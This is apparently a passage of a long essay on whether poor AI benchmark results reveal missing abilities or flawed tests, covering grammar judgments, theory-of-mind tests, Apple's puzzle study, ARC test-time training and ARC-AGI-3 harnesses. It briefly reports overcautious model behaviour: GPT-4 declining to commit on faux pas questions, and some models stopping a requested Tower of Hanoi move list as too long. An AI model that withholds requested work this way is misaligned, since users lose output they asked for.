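In *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) asked three OpenAI models whether sentences were grammatically correct. They used 80 sentences, half ungrammatical, and asked about each one ten times. The models were right 57.2% of the time and answered "yes" 74.7% of the time. Human volunteers did much better on the ungrammatical sentences and gave more consistent answers. Taking each model's most frequent answer to a sentence strengthened the bias toward "yes", so inconsistency doesn't explain the models' low score. Dentella and colleagues concluded that the models had not learned the relevant rules.

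The objection to this method predates the study. In *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, Jennifer Hu and Roger Levy measured how closely models' answers about language match the probabilities the models assign. The correlation was 0.63 to 0.79 when the task was to predict the next word, but fell to 0.2 when the task was to judge a sentence. The models also judged better when they saw a good and a bad version together than when they saw one sentence alone. Hu and Levy concluded that failing to answer such questions is not conclusive evidence that a model lacks the grammar.

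Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, paired each of Dentella and colleagues' sentences with a new one that differed only in the grammatical feature under test, then checked to which of the two a model assigned the higher probability. The models favored the grammatical sentence nearly every time on seven of the eight constructions. The exception was nesting one clause inside another, where the people in the original study had scored only 47.1%.

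Hu and colleagues also noticed that the people had pressed one of two keys, while the models had answered freely. They reran the questions with the instruction the people had seen, which was to answer C if the sentence was correct and N if it was not. With this prompt, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 beat the human volunteers, but text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, two of the three models in the original study, stayed near chance. Those two models still judged sentences badly with the better prompt, so the rerun overturned only the inference that bad judgments meant missing grammar.

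Some of the marking was doubtful in both the original study and the rerun. Dentella and colleagues counted "Gary still perhaps drives to work" as ungrammatical, but 43% of their volunteers accepted sentences of that type. In the rerun, one older model replied "I will be meeting with John and Karen C", and Hu and colleagues recorded this as a C. Goldberg, Rakshit and Hu found that GPT-4o could match the judgments of either ordinary speakers or experts, depending on how the prompt framed the question. A model can therefore lose marks by applying a standard the tester did not intend.

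The original researchers, Leivada, Günther and Dentella, objected in *Reply to Hu et al* (2024) that the rerun held people and models to different standards. People had judged one sentence at a time, whereas the models only had to rank two. The researchers looked for a probability cutoff that would separate all the grammatical sentences from all the ungrammatical ones. The best cutoff was right 60% of the time for text-davinci-002 and 58% for text-davinci-003, about as accurate as the models' original answers.

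This is a fair criticism of the claim that the models judge grammar as people do, but a weaker argument that they lack grammar, because a sentence's probability also depends on its length, words and meaning. "The key to the cabinets are on the table" is ungrammatical, but it may well be more probable than a long, correct sentence about a rusty key. Unlike a single cutoff, a matched pair cancels out most of these influences.

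Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models contain a signal for grammar separate from the probability they assign to a sentence. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, they took 50,000 ordinary sentences, damaged a copy of each by inserting, deleting or shuffling words, and trained a probe to tell the originals from the damaged copies. They then tested the probe on sentences that linguists had labelled. It was better than probability at telling individual grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, but worse than probability at telling plausible sentences from implausible ones.

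The probe also worked in languages it had not been trained on. With Google's 9-billion-weight Gemma 2, a probe trained on English scored a randomly chosen grammatical Swedish sentence above an ungrammatical one 83% of the time, compared with 66% when the sentences were scored by probability. This is evidence that models of this kind hold information about the grammar of single sentences, which the cutoff test had not detected. As with the letter-counting probes, the models may still be unable to use that information when someone asks. Wang and colleagues also did not test the models from the original dispute.

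### Lisa and the curtains

GPT-4 did poorly at recognising a faux pas because it tended not to commit to an answer. In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (2024), Strachan, Albergo and colleagues gave language models and people tests about what others know, believe and intend. GPT-4 matched or beat people on everything except recognising a faux pas. In one story, Jill has just put up new curtains in her new house. Her friend Lisa arrives, calls them horrible and says she hopes Jill will replace them. The key question is whether Lisa knew the curtains were new.

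The test asks whether Lisa knew, and the answer marked correct is no. GPT-4 correctly said that Jill would feel hurt, but usually replied that the story did not make clear what Lisa knew. Only two of 349 responses from the GPT models said that the speaker had known. Strachan and colleagues considered three explanations: the models could not infer what Lisa knew, they could not rank the possibilities, or they ranked them correctly but did not choose one.

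To find out, the researchers asked whether Lisa was more likely to have known or not. GPT-4 then answered every item correctly. GPT-3.5 also improved, though it sometimes needed a further prompt. Changing only the question overturned the failure, with the same weights. The failure is also partly a dispute about marking. The story never states what Lisa knew, so "unclear" is logically defensible, even though most people would draw the obvious conclusion.

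A model could get a perfect score on the new question through bias alone, because the right answer was still the same for every story. Any model that tended to answer that people don't know things would pass, just as a model that tended to answer "prime" passed the first test of GPT-4. Such a bias could explain why the 70-billion-weight Llama 2, the weakest model on the other tests, had beaten people on the original faux pas questions. To check, Strachan and colleagues wrote new versions of the stories that varied how likely the speaker was to know. They concluded that Llama 2's success was illusory and probably came from a bias toward answering that the speaker didn't know, while GPT-4's failure came from excessive caution.

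The same study shows why people should also be tested on the variants that models fail. Earlier critics had found that GPT models failed a standard test of false beliefs after small changes, such as making a container transparent. Strachan and colleagues reproduced those failures, then gave the changed stories to 757 people, who also failed on half of the changes.

### Apple's puzzles and the length of a correct answer

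In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, on four puzzles of increasing size. On each puzzle, accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain size. The paper also reported that models wrote more reasoning as the puzzles grew, then less as they approached that size. Many readers took these results as proof that reasoning models do not reason.

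In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. To move N disks, the solver moves the top N − 1 out of the way, moves the largest, and moves the N − 1 back on top. The number of moves is therefore M(N) = 2M(N − 1) + 1, with M(1) = 1, which gives M(N) = 2^N − 1. The Apple researchers asked for the complete list of moves, and one illegal move made the whole answer wrong.

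The table uses an estimate of about ten tokens to write each move. Its last column gives the chance that a model will produce a perfect list if it gets each move right 99.9% of the time and its errors are independent.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens needed | Chance of a perfect list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | Almost zero |
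| 20 | 1,048,575 | 10,485,750 | Almost zero |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet could write at most 64,000 tokens in these tests, too few to list the moves for 15 or 20 disks, so its zeros there don't measure its reasoning. The last column shows that we would also expect falling scores from a model that knows the method but makes rare mistakes.

Alex Lawsen raised the problem of the output limit in a reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which listed Anthropic's Claude Opus as a co-author. Lawsen also pointed out that some models had described the pattern and then stopped, saying the full list would be too long. When the prompt asked for a short program to print the moves, several models wrote a correct one for 15 disks. Lawsen later said that the reply had started as a joke and contained mistakes. The program test also measures something different, because a model can recall the recursive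 program, a standard textbook exercise, without being able to carry out a thousand moves.

The reply's strongest objection concerned the river-crossing puzzle. Several pairs of an actor and an agent must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another pair's agent unless their own agent is present. If the boat holds three people, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs. The Apple researchers included such cases and marked every answer to them as a failure, so those results are invalid.

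Neither objection accounts for the failures on smaller puzzles. By ten disks, the models' accuracy was at or near zero, although a full list of moves needs only about 10,000 tokens. Claude could have written the list twice, once in its reasoning and once in its answer, and stayed well within its token limit. Rare slips could explain some of this loss, but a model with 99.9% accuracy per move should still have produced a perfect list about a third of the time. When the Apple researchers put the solution method in the prompt, the models still failed at about the same puzzle size, so the difficulty was in carrying out the steps.

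*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, 2025) reran both puzzles. Asking for the Tower of Hanoi moves a few at a time shortened the outputs required, but models still failed at around eight disks. On solvable river crossings, models succeeded with more than 100 pairs, far more than in the Apple paper. Puzzles of that size are easier than they sound, because they need a boat with at least four places, and then a simple routine always works: two pairs cross, one pair comes back, and so on.

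The number of moves a puzzle requires is a poor guide to its difficulty. The river-crossing puzzle with three pairs and a two-person boat can be solved in eleven moves, yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed it while solving Tower of Hanoi puzzles that take 31. That failure cannot be due to the output limit or to the puzzle being unsolvable.

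## Did test-time training reveal an ability on abstraction puzzles or create one?

The best-known reversal of 2024 came on ARC, a collection of colored-grid puzzles on which language models had scored close to zero for years. Several teams briefly trained a model on the examples in each puzzle just before it answered, a method called test-time training, and scores rose several-fold. Because this training changed the models' weights, it may have taught them something they lacked. The evidence suggests that they learned each puzzle's rule during the test but relied on a general skill from earlier training, which included practice on artificial puzzles of the same kind.

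### Colored grids and a hidden rule

The AI researcher François Chollet published ARC in 2019, and its first version is now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle has two to seven demonstrations, which are pairs of input and output grids, and one to three test inputs without outputs. A grid has up to 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell has one of ten colors. In a simple puzzle, for example, every input might contain several gray shapes, and the output might be the same grid with the largest shape painted red. The solver must infer the rule from the demonstrations and produce the whole output grid for each test input. One wrong cell makes an answer wrong, but the solver gets two attempts. A ten-by-ten grid can be colored in 10^100 ways, so the chance level is effectively zero. Language models usually receive the grids as rows of digits, where each digit stands for a color.

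Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) explain in *ARC Prize 2024* that the puzzles are meant to test general intelligence. Chollet defines this as the ability to efficiently learn new skills for problems that a system's makers did not prepare it for. A model can do well on most tests by recalling similar questions, but every ARC puzzle follows a different rule. Solving one takes only ideas that children have by about the age of four, such as objects, small numbers and basic spatial relations. Two people who tried the 100 puzzles in the private test set scored 97% and 98%, and between them they solved every one.

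GPT-3 scored 0% on the public evaluation puzzles when testers prompted it directly. By 2024, GPT-4o scored 5% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 14% on a semi-private set of 100 puzzles, which the contest's organiser, ARC Prize, uses to test outside models and does not publish. Chollet and colleagues took these results as evidence that a model with fixed weights can relate new situations to ones in its training data but cannot recombine what it has learned to handle a truly new task. They wrote that no fixed-weight system that predicted the output grid directly had scored above 11%, a figure that must exclude Claude's 14% or refer to a different set of puzzles.

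### Training a model on one puzzle

Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024) describe the method in detail in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, using Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion weights. Suppose a puzzle has three demonstrations, A, B and C. The model isn't given the correct output for the test input, so it trains on practice puzzles that the software makes by treating one of the demonstrations as the question. It practises predicting C's output from A and B, B's output from A and C, and A's output from B and C. Akyürek and colleagues call these leave-one-out tasks.

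Three practice puzzles is a small set, so the software makes altered copies. It rotates, flips, enlarges or recolors every grid in a practice puzzle in the same way, and shuffles the order of the demonstrations. Rotating the invented puzzle leaves its rule intact, while recoloring it might change the rule to painting the largest shape green. Either way, the copy is a consistent puzzle with a known answer. Akyürek and colleagues limited the practice set to 250 examples per puzzle.

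The software then measures how improbable the correct grids are according to the model, a quantity called the loss. When A and B come first and C is the question, it is

loss = −log P(B's output | A, B's input) − log P(C's output | A, B, C's input).

The formula leaves out A's output because nobody could infer the rule before seeing a demonstration. The software goes through the practice set twice, adjusting the weights in small steps that reduce the loss.

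It leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a set of additions to them, called an adapter. For each large table of weights W that it adapts, it trains two thin tables, U and V, and the model then uses W plus a multiple of their product UV. A table with 2,048 rows and 2,048 columns contains about 4.2 million numbers, but U and V together contain only about 524,000 when each is 128 numbers wide. Each puzzle gets its own adapter, which the software discards before moving on to the next.

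Finally, the adapted model answers the real question several times, using greedy decoding on rotated and flipped versions of the puzzle, each with the demonstrations in two orders. The software reverses each rotation or flip so the answers can be compared. It keeps the three most common grids for each transformation, then submits the top two from a second vote among these as its two attempts. The whole process takes about seven minutes per puzzle on one data-center chip.

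### How much it helped

Akyürek and colleagues compared versions of the method on 80 puzzles from the public evaluation set, 20 at each of four difficulty levels. They report that test-time training raised the 1-billion-weight model's accuracy from 5% to 29%. These figures appear to be puzzle counts, because the paper also describes a loss of 16 puzzles as a 55% drop, which is correct if the full method solved 29. If so, accuracy rose from about 6% to 36%. Elsewhere the paper reports a gain of 27.5 points, which would mean the model solved seven puzzles before test-time training instead of five.

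| Version of the method (1 billion weights) | Puzzles solved out of 80 |
|---|---|
| No test-time training | 5 |
| Full method | 29 |
| No rotated, recolored or otherwise altered copies | 13 |
| Practice on single input-output pairs, without other demonstrations | 18 |
| One adapter shared by all puzzles | 22 |
| Loss on the held-out output only | 26 |

The altered copies made the largest difference. They draw on the human knowledge that rotating an ARC puzzle or swapping its colors leaves a valid puzzle. Leave-one-out practice also beat training on single pairs by 11 puzzles. It trains the model to infer a rule from examples rather than just apply one, as single pairs do.

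Test-time training raised the 8-billion-weight model's score on all 400 public evaluation puzzles from 18.3% to 47.1%. The better-known figure of 53.0% comes from applying the method to a model that another team had prepared for its own system, BARC. That model had scored 39.3% with the BARC team's form of test-time training. Adding BARC's second component, which writes programs to solve puzzles, raised the 53.0% score to 61.9%, or 62.8% in the results table. The average person scores 60.2% on these puzzles.

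The combined system scored only 47.5% on the semi-private puzzles. Akyürek and colleagues had tuned their settings on 80 of the public puzzles, and Llama's training data may have included public puzzles. The sets may also differ in difficulty, as Chollet and colleagues acknowledge. Still, 47.5% was far above GPT-4o's 5% on the same set. In the 2024 ARC Prize contest, the best score on fully private puzzles rose from 33% to 55.5%. MindsAI, the team with that score, used test-time training, as did the official winners, who scored 53.5%.

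### What could the model have had beforehand?

Any solver, human or model, has to learn a puzzle's rule from the demonstrations. Test-time training that works must therefore teach the model at least that rule, such as that the largest shape turns red. But it might have revealed, rather than created, the general skill of finding such rules, which requires recognising shapes, comparing their sizes and noticing what changes between two grids. If Llama already had this skill and ordinary prompting failed to bring it out, the early low scores were misleading in the same way as GPT-3's direct answers to word problems.

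Before testing Llama, however, Akyürek and colleagues trained all of its weights on artificial puzzles, in up to 16,000 updates of 32 examples each. Some puzzles were new versions of ARC's 400 training puzzles, and others came from 6,426 small programs that GPT-4 and GPT-4o had written to generate puzzles. The model that solved five of the 80 puzzles had therefore already been trained for this kind of task, and its weights changed again during the test. The same test-time method reached 47.1% starting from this preparation and 53.0% starting from BARC's, so the earlier training affected the final score. The puzzles from the GPT-4 and GPT-4o programs do not seem to have been essential, since leaving them out improved results after test-time training.

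Akyürek and colleagues also tried the method without special preparation, on 27 mostly verbal tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. Llama 3.1, with 8 billion weights, scored 40.9% with no examples, 50.5% with ten examples in the prompt, and 57.8% after training on the same ten examples. The model had the same information about each task whether it was prompted with the ten examples or trained on them, so it must have made better use of that information after training. It may already have had a skill that prompting only partly brought out, or it may learn more from ten examples when its weights can change. Among individual tasks, training greatly improved bracket matching but lowered accuracy on evaluating expressions such as "not (true and false)" from 85.7% to 80.4%.

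One way to tell whether a change revealed an ability or taught it is to estimate how much information the change gave the model. "Let's think step by step" contains no arithmetic, so it cannot have taught text-davinci-002 to add. Demonstrations contain much more information. A cell with ten possible colors holds at most log₂10, or about 3.3 bits, so three output grids of 100 cells each hold at most about 1,000 bits. Picking one rule out of a million takes only about 20 bits, so the demonstrations can easily teach a particular rule. But 1,000 bits seem far too few to teach a model what a shape is or how to compare two grids, which suggests that these skills came from somewhere else.

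### Starting from random weights

That last step can be tested by applying the same kind of training to a network with random weights. If it also succeeds, test-time training can create the skill. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, describe CompressARC, a network with only 76,000 weights. For each puzzle, it starts from random weights and trains for about 20 minutes on that puzzle alone before answering. It solves 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles without having seen any other puzzle or any text. Its designers built in some knowledge by structuring the network to treat rotated and recolored grids alike, but its initial weights held no ability for the training to reveal.

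*Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC* (Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck, October 2026) reported a controlled comparison using two small networks that do not process language. VARC has 18 million weights and treats a grid as an image, while TRM has 7 million and revises its answer repeatedly. Some versions started from random weights, and others first trained on ARC's 400 training puzzles. Each then trained separately on every evaluation puzzle.

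Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck measured training by the number of demonstration pairs shown to the network, counting repeats: B = D × V × P, where D is the number of demonstrations, V the number of rotated, flipped or recolored versions, and P the number of times the network sees each version. With three demonstrations, 51 versions and 100 showings, B is 15,300. With 1,001 versions, it is 300,300. The table gives the best score for each network and amount of training across the settings they tried.

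| Network | Earlier training on ARC puzzles | 15,300 pairs at test time | 300,300 pairs at test time |
|---|---|---|---|
| VARC | None | 26.1% | 35.5% |
| VARC | Yes | 34.9% | 40.0% |
| TRM | None | 2.4% | 19.6% |
| TRM | Yes | 32.3% | 37.5% |

With enough training on each puzzle, VARC scored almost as well starting from random weights as it did after training on other puzzles, so test-time training created most of this network's ability. TRM depended much more on earlier training, especially when training on the test puzzle was brief. Each score comes from a single run, so small differences may be noise, but the gap between 2.4% and 32.3% is far too large for that.

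Llama's adapters had much less training than either network. For a puzzle with three demonstrations, 250 practice examples shown twice amount to about 1,500 pairs, a tenth of the smaller training budget in the table. The models differ too much for an exact comparison, but it seems unlikely that Llama built a general puzzle-solving skill from so little training, so most of that skill must already have been in its weights when the test began.

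Llama's ability could have come from text or from the artificial puzzles. TRM's results show that text isn't necessary, since practice on 400 puzzles raised its score with short test-time training from 2.4% to 32.3%. The artificial puzzles could have done the same for Llama, which weakens the case that test-time training revealed an ability the original language model already had. Chollet and colleagues proposed in their 2024 report that test-time training recombines building blocks already in a language model's weights. Their account is plausible for Llama, but it cannot explain CompressARC, which starts with no learned building blocks.

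Another useful control would be to train the adapter only on puzzles other than the one being tested. Any improvement would then have to come from general practice or familiarity with the format, because the adapter would have no access to the new rule. Akyürek and colleagues ran a similar experiment with a shared adapter, which solved 22 puzzles, compared with 29 for separate adapters and five with no adapter. But its training data included the demonstrations of every test puzzle, so it may have learned many rules at once. Pairing inputs with the wrong outputs, much as Min and colleagues randomised the labels in few-shot prompts, would show whether the model was learning the rule at all.

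### Does the original model ever produce the right answer?

A more direct test is to sample many answers from the model with its original weights. If a correct one appears, later training may only have made it more probable. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied this test to a common form of reinforcement learning for reasoning models, in which a model attempts problems, software checks the final answers, and training makes successful outputs more probable.

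Their measure, pass@k, counts a problem as solved if at least one of k samples is correct. For a model that solves a problem with probability p on each try, this happens with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. A success rate of 1% gives a 1% chance with one sample but about 72% with 128. Suppose that before training, a model has a 10% success rate on 60 of 100 problems and never solves the rest. After training, it has a 60% success rate on 50 problems and never solves the others. With one sample per problem, the score rises from 6% to 30%. With 128, it falls from just under 60% to 50%.

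Yue and colleagues tested models from the Qwen and Llama families on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one sample, but the original models caught up and overtook them as the number of samples grew. On one set of mathematics problems, the original 32-billion-weight model led by about nine points at 128 samples. On a harder set, one trained model was nearly 30 points ahead with one sample and still lost its lead. They concluded that this kind of training mostly makes a model more likely to sample solutions it could already produce, and may also narrow the range of problems it solves.

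With hundreds of tries, a model may reach a correct number through faulty reasoning, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems that each model had solved. On GSM8K, the original model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On a harder competition, the original model had valid solutions for five of the six problems they could judge. Lucky guesses were less likely in programming, because the code had to pass a series of tests.

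The choice of k, the number of samples per problem, matters a lot. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that with an astronomically large k, even random tokens would eventually spell out a proof. They used at most about a thousand samples in their main comparisons, which is within an ordinary research budget. But a user with 128 different answers still has to find the right one, and a model that needs that many samples has the ability only if such sampling counts as a reasonable way of asking. Training that raises a success rate from 0.5% to 60% would make a large practical difference even if the model could already produce every solution with enough samples before training.

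Yue and colleagues limited their conclusion to the training methods of the time. They also found that training a weaker model on a stronger model's solutions can expand the range of problems it can solve, which by this test counts as teaching. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) disagrees with them about reinforcement learning, arguing that it can take a model beyond its original limits when the problems follow a planned sequence, or curriculum. Whether training reveals an ability or teaches one can therefore depend on the kind of training.

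For ARC, the closest equivalent is a 2024 experiment by Ryan Greenblatt, which Chollet and colleagues describe. Greenblatt had GPT-4o write thousands of Python programs for each puzzle. Software ran them on the demonstrations, GPT-4o revised the most promising failures, and the best programs produced the answers. This method scored 43% on the semi-private puzzles, compared with 5% for GPT-4o with a direct prompt. With the same weights, GPT-4o and the software around it together solved many puzzles that GPT-4o had failed when prompted directly.

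Some of the credit belongs to the search. A contestant's program that tried combinations of hand-written operations, without a language model, reached 40% on the private set. All the 2020 contest entries together, mostly searches of this kind, had solved 49% of it. Checking programs against the demonstrations is also a powerful filter, and it is unavailable when a model predicts the grid directly. Still, GPT-4o had to propose a suitable program before the software could select it, and thousands of random Python programs would not contain one.

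Greenblatt's result shows that a language model with fixed weights could do far more on ARC than its direct answers suggested, but it does not show the same for the much smaller Llama models. Akyürek and colleagues used greedy decoding because early experiments with random sampling had brought no improvement. That lack of improvement is weak evidence that correct grids were uncommon among Llama's other outputs, but ruling them out would take many more samples from the model as it was before test-time training.

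### Right answers that never appear

A model may have the information it needs to answer a question even if a thousand sampled answers are all wrong. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) compared what three open models expressed in their outputs with what a probe could read from their internal activations. It used about 1,700 questions about who married whom, who wrote a book, which company made a product and which record label released a musician's work.

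Gekhman and colleagues score correct and incorrect answers to a question, then define a model's knowledge of that fact as the share of correct-incorrect pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. Two correct answers and three incorrect ones make six pairs, so if the correct answer scores higher in five, the model's knowledge is 5/6. The scores can be external, using only the probabilities the model gives to tokens, or internal, using its intermediate computations. A model has hidden knowledge if an internal score ranks answers better than every external score.

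The external scores were the probability of the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability that the model would call the answer true. The internal score came from a simple classifier trained on about 2,000 other questions. The internal score was better for all three models, by an average of 40% in relative terms. The gap was 57% for Gemma 2 but only 14% for Llama 3, so the amount of hidden knowledge varies widely between models.

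For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. Gekhman and colleagues then added the correct answer to each set by hand. On 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked it above every wrong answer, although the model had never produced it in sampling. Repeated sampling alone would have suggested that the model lacked these facts, so a method that later brought them out might look as if it had added them.

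The classifier also had training, which raises the same question of whether training revealed knowledge or taught it. It was trained on questions about other facts, so it could not have learned from the labels who married a particular person in the test. It could have learned general signs of a plausible answer, and the answers added by hand differ from the rest because they did not come from the model. These signs might help explain some of the 9%, though the correct answer would rarely rank first among many candidates by luck alone. When the classifier chose from answers the models had sampled, accuracy rose by 12% in relative terms over greedy decoding. Some of the hidden knowledge was therefore usable without changing the language models' weights.

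A similar test on ARC would train a classifier on one set of puzzles to separate correct grids from near misses, then apply it to new puzzles before any test-time training. If the classifier worked on the new puzzles, that would suggest the model already contained some information about the rule. A failure would be weaker evidence that it didn't, because the information could be present in a form that a simple classifier cannot detect.

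### Harder puzzles and stronger models

In 2025, ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2, which keeps the format but uses more complex rules. At least two members of the public solved each puzzle. Small networks trained only on ARC puzzles, or on generated versions of them, did far worse on the new set.

| System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| CompressARC, trained on one puzzle at a time | 20% | 4% |
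| TRM, as its developer trained it | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| VARC, with extra generated examples | 54.5% | 8.3% |

Vakde reports a similar fall to 7% for a small transformer trained from scratch in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*. NVARC, which won the 2025 contest, scored 24.03% on private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. It extended the language-model method that won in 2024, combining test-time training with a large amount of artificial data. On harder rules, then, a few demonstrations were a poor substitute for broad preparation. But NVARC's advantage may not have come from text. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that a model with 76 million weights, also trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard in the 2026 contest.

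Updating the weights for each puzzle also proved unnecessary for stronger models. Chollet and colleagues verified a harness for Gemini 3 Pro that repeatedly checked and revised the model's answers. The harness raised the ARC-AGI-2 score from 31% to 54% without changing the weights, but it also raised the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31. By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2.

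These scores show that some language models can solve such puzzles, but training on similar puzzles may explain part of the scores. When Chollet and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, its reasoning referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the usual ARC color code, although the prompt contained only grids of numbers and mentioned neither ARC nor colors. They concluded that Gemini's training data included a good deal of ARC material, but they could not measure how much this helped. Keeping a test set private cannot fully prevent this problem if its puzzles resemble the public ones closely enough.

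Contest entries running offline on limited hardware also passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2 in 2026. According to Faisal, four teams did so on the private puzzles, and the best entry, by Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard. It runs several copies of an open language model as agents that write and test programs for each puzzle. Another agent then inspects and revises the results. One of the selected versions had extra reinforcement learning, but it loaded those weights once at the start and did not train a new adapter for each puzzle. The programs contain what the agents learn about a particular rule, so the method is closer to Greenblatt's use of GPT-4o than to test-time training.

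## Why did saved reasoning change the ARC-AGI-3 results?

In March 2026, ARC Prize released a set of small computer games as a successor to its colored-grid puzzles and reported that leading language models scored below 1% on them. In July, OpenAI ran its model GPT-5.6 Sol with two settings that preserved more of the model's earlier work, and the score on the public games almost tripled with the same weights. Players must work out hidden rules and keep using them over hundreds of moves, and the official harness had been discarding much of what the model worked out. By September the best score was close to 100%, but much of that further rise came from a stronger model.

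### Games without instructions

Each ARC-AGI-3 game appears as a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colors. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, and nothing changes until the player acts. No one tells the player the rules or the goal. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 games, of which 25 are public, 55 semi-private and 55 fully private. Each game has several levels, starting with an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned so far. A player is unlikely to get far by luck, because ARC Prize required that long runs of random moves fail to beat any level after the first.

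The score for each level depends on how many actions the model takes, and reasoning between moves doesn't count as an action. If h is the human baseline (roughly the median number of actions among people who finished the level) and a is the model's number of actions, the model scores about (h/a)². If the baseline is 10 actions, a model that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%.

Later levels count more toward a game's score. In a six-level game, the levels are weighted from 1 to 6, for a total of 21. A model that completes the first three levels at human speed and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/21, or 28.6%. If it needs twice as many actions as people on each of those levels, it scores only 7.1%. A modest difference in skill can therefore change the score a lot.

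ARC Prize reported that people could solve 100% of the games. Ten members of the public tried each game, and a game qualified if at least two of them finished every level, so the figure does not show that a typical person could solve them all. OpenAI later estimated from the gameplay logs that the average tester scored 48%.

| Model at launch | Score on the semi-private games |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
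| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.40% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.20% |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.10% |

A model that completes only the first level of a six-level game at human speed earns 4.8% for that game, so doing this in about one game in ten would give it an overall score of 0.5%. The news site The Decoder reported ARC Prize's view that the results showed how far AI remained from human-like adaptability.

In May, ARC Prize examined 160 recorded games by two newer models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which had scored 0.43% and 0.18%. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* attributed the low scores to the models themselves. The models identified what a key did but didn't turn it into a general rule, mistook the games for familiar ones such as Tetris, and beat levels without learning from them. In one game, Opus 4.7 cleared the first level in 37 actions despite misinterpreting a click as teleporting its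 character. The second level required pushing and matching shapes, and Opus never recovered from its mistake.

When GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in July, The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* also took the result as a sign that AI struggles with fluid intelligence, the ability to handle new problems. It contrasted the score with those of people who "reliably score >90%", a figure far above OpenAI's estimate for the average tester.

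### What the official harness discarded

Reasoning models write a private chain of thought before each visible reply. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI reported that the official harness deleted this private reasoning after every move. GPT-5.6 Sol could still see past moves and the short notes beside them, but not the plans and inferences that had led to them, so it had to work out the game again each turn.

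The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, the history could hold only about 42 grids. Many games run to more than 200 moves. A model that forgot a rule could test it again, but the extra actions would lower its score.

The model's one way to keep information was to write it in its visible reply, which stayed in the history until the harness dropped that message. The launch prompt included the sentence "Your entire reply will be carried to the next turn". To benefit, the model had to infer that its private reasoning would disappear and copy the important parts into its replies.

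OpenAI changed both parts of the harness. Its version sent the model's earlier reasoning back with each request and replaced old material with a summary when the conversation grew too long (compaction). OpenAI already used both settings in ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool, and had trained its models to work with them.

| GPT-5.6 Sol on the 25 public games | Score |
|---|---|
| Official harness | 13.3% |
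| Saved reasoning and compaction | 38.3% |

The model also wrote about a sixth as many tokens, because it no longer had to interpret the game from scratch before each move. The settings removed only part of the failure, since the new score was still below the 48% that OpenAI estimated for the average human tester.

The 7.8% score comes from the semi-private games, so it does not belong in this comparison. Claude Opus 5's official score of 30.2% also comes from those games, so the 38.3% does not show that GPT-5.6 Sol had overtaken it. ARC Prize's descriptions of the games make it hard to adjust for the difference. ARC Prize called the public games easier than the private ones in its launch paper, but it calls them harder than the semi-private ones in its current *Official Testing Policy*.

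### Summaries, notes and saved reasoning

OpenAI reported only the combined effect of its two settings. Lencevicius (2026), in *When the harness decides success*, tried to separate the two effects, starting with an artificial task in which a model learns a fact and needs it many steps later to pick the right option out of ten.

With the full history, OpenAI's small GPT-6 Luna was right in all 200 trials. Lencevicius then made the harness drop old messages. When the model could look the fact up again, it did so and was still right every time, but when it could not, it was right in only 15 of 200 trials, close to the chance level of 10%.

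Inviting the model to carry information forward in its replies raised its success rate from 7.5% to 28.5%. Whenever the model wrote the fact in its notes, it used the fact correctly, but it wrote the fact down in only 21.5% of trials.

Lencevicius also tested Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on four ARC-AGI-3 games, changing the harness one part at a time. By then, ARC Prize offered two official harnesses. The Standard harness still dropped old messages and private reasoning, while the Provider Adapter used the context-management features each developer had built for its own models.

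| Harness | Old messages | Prompt invites notes | Earlier reasoning sent back | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
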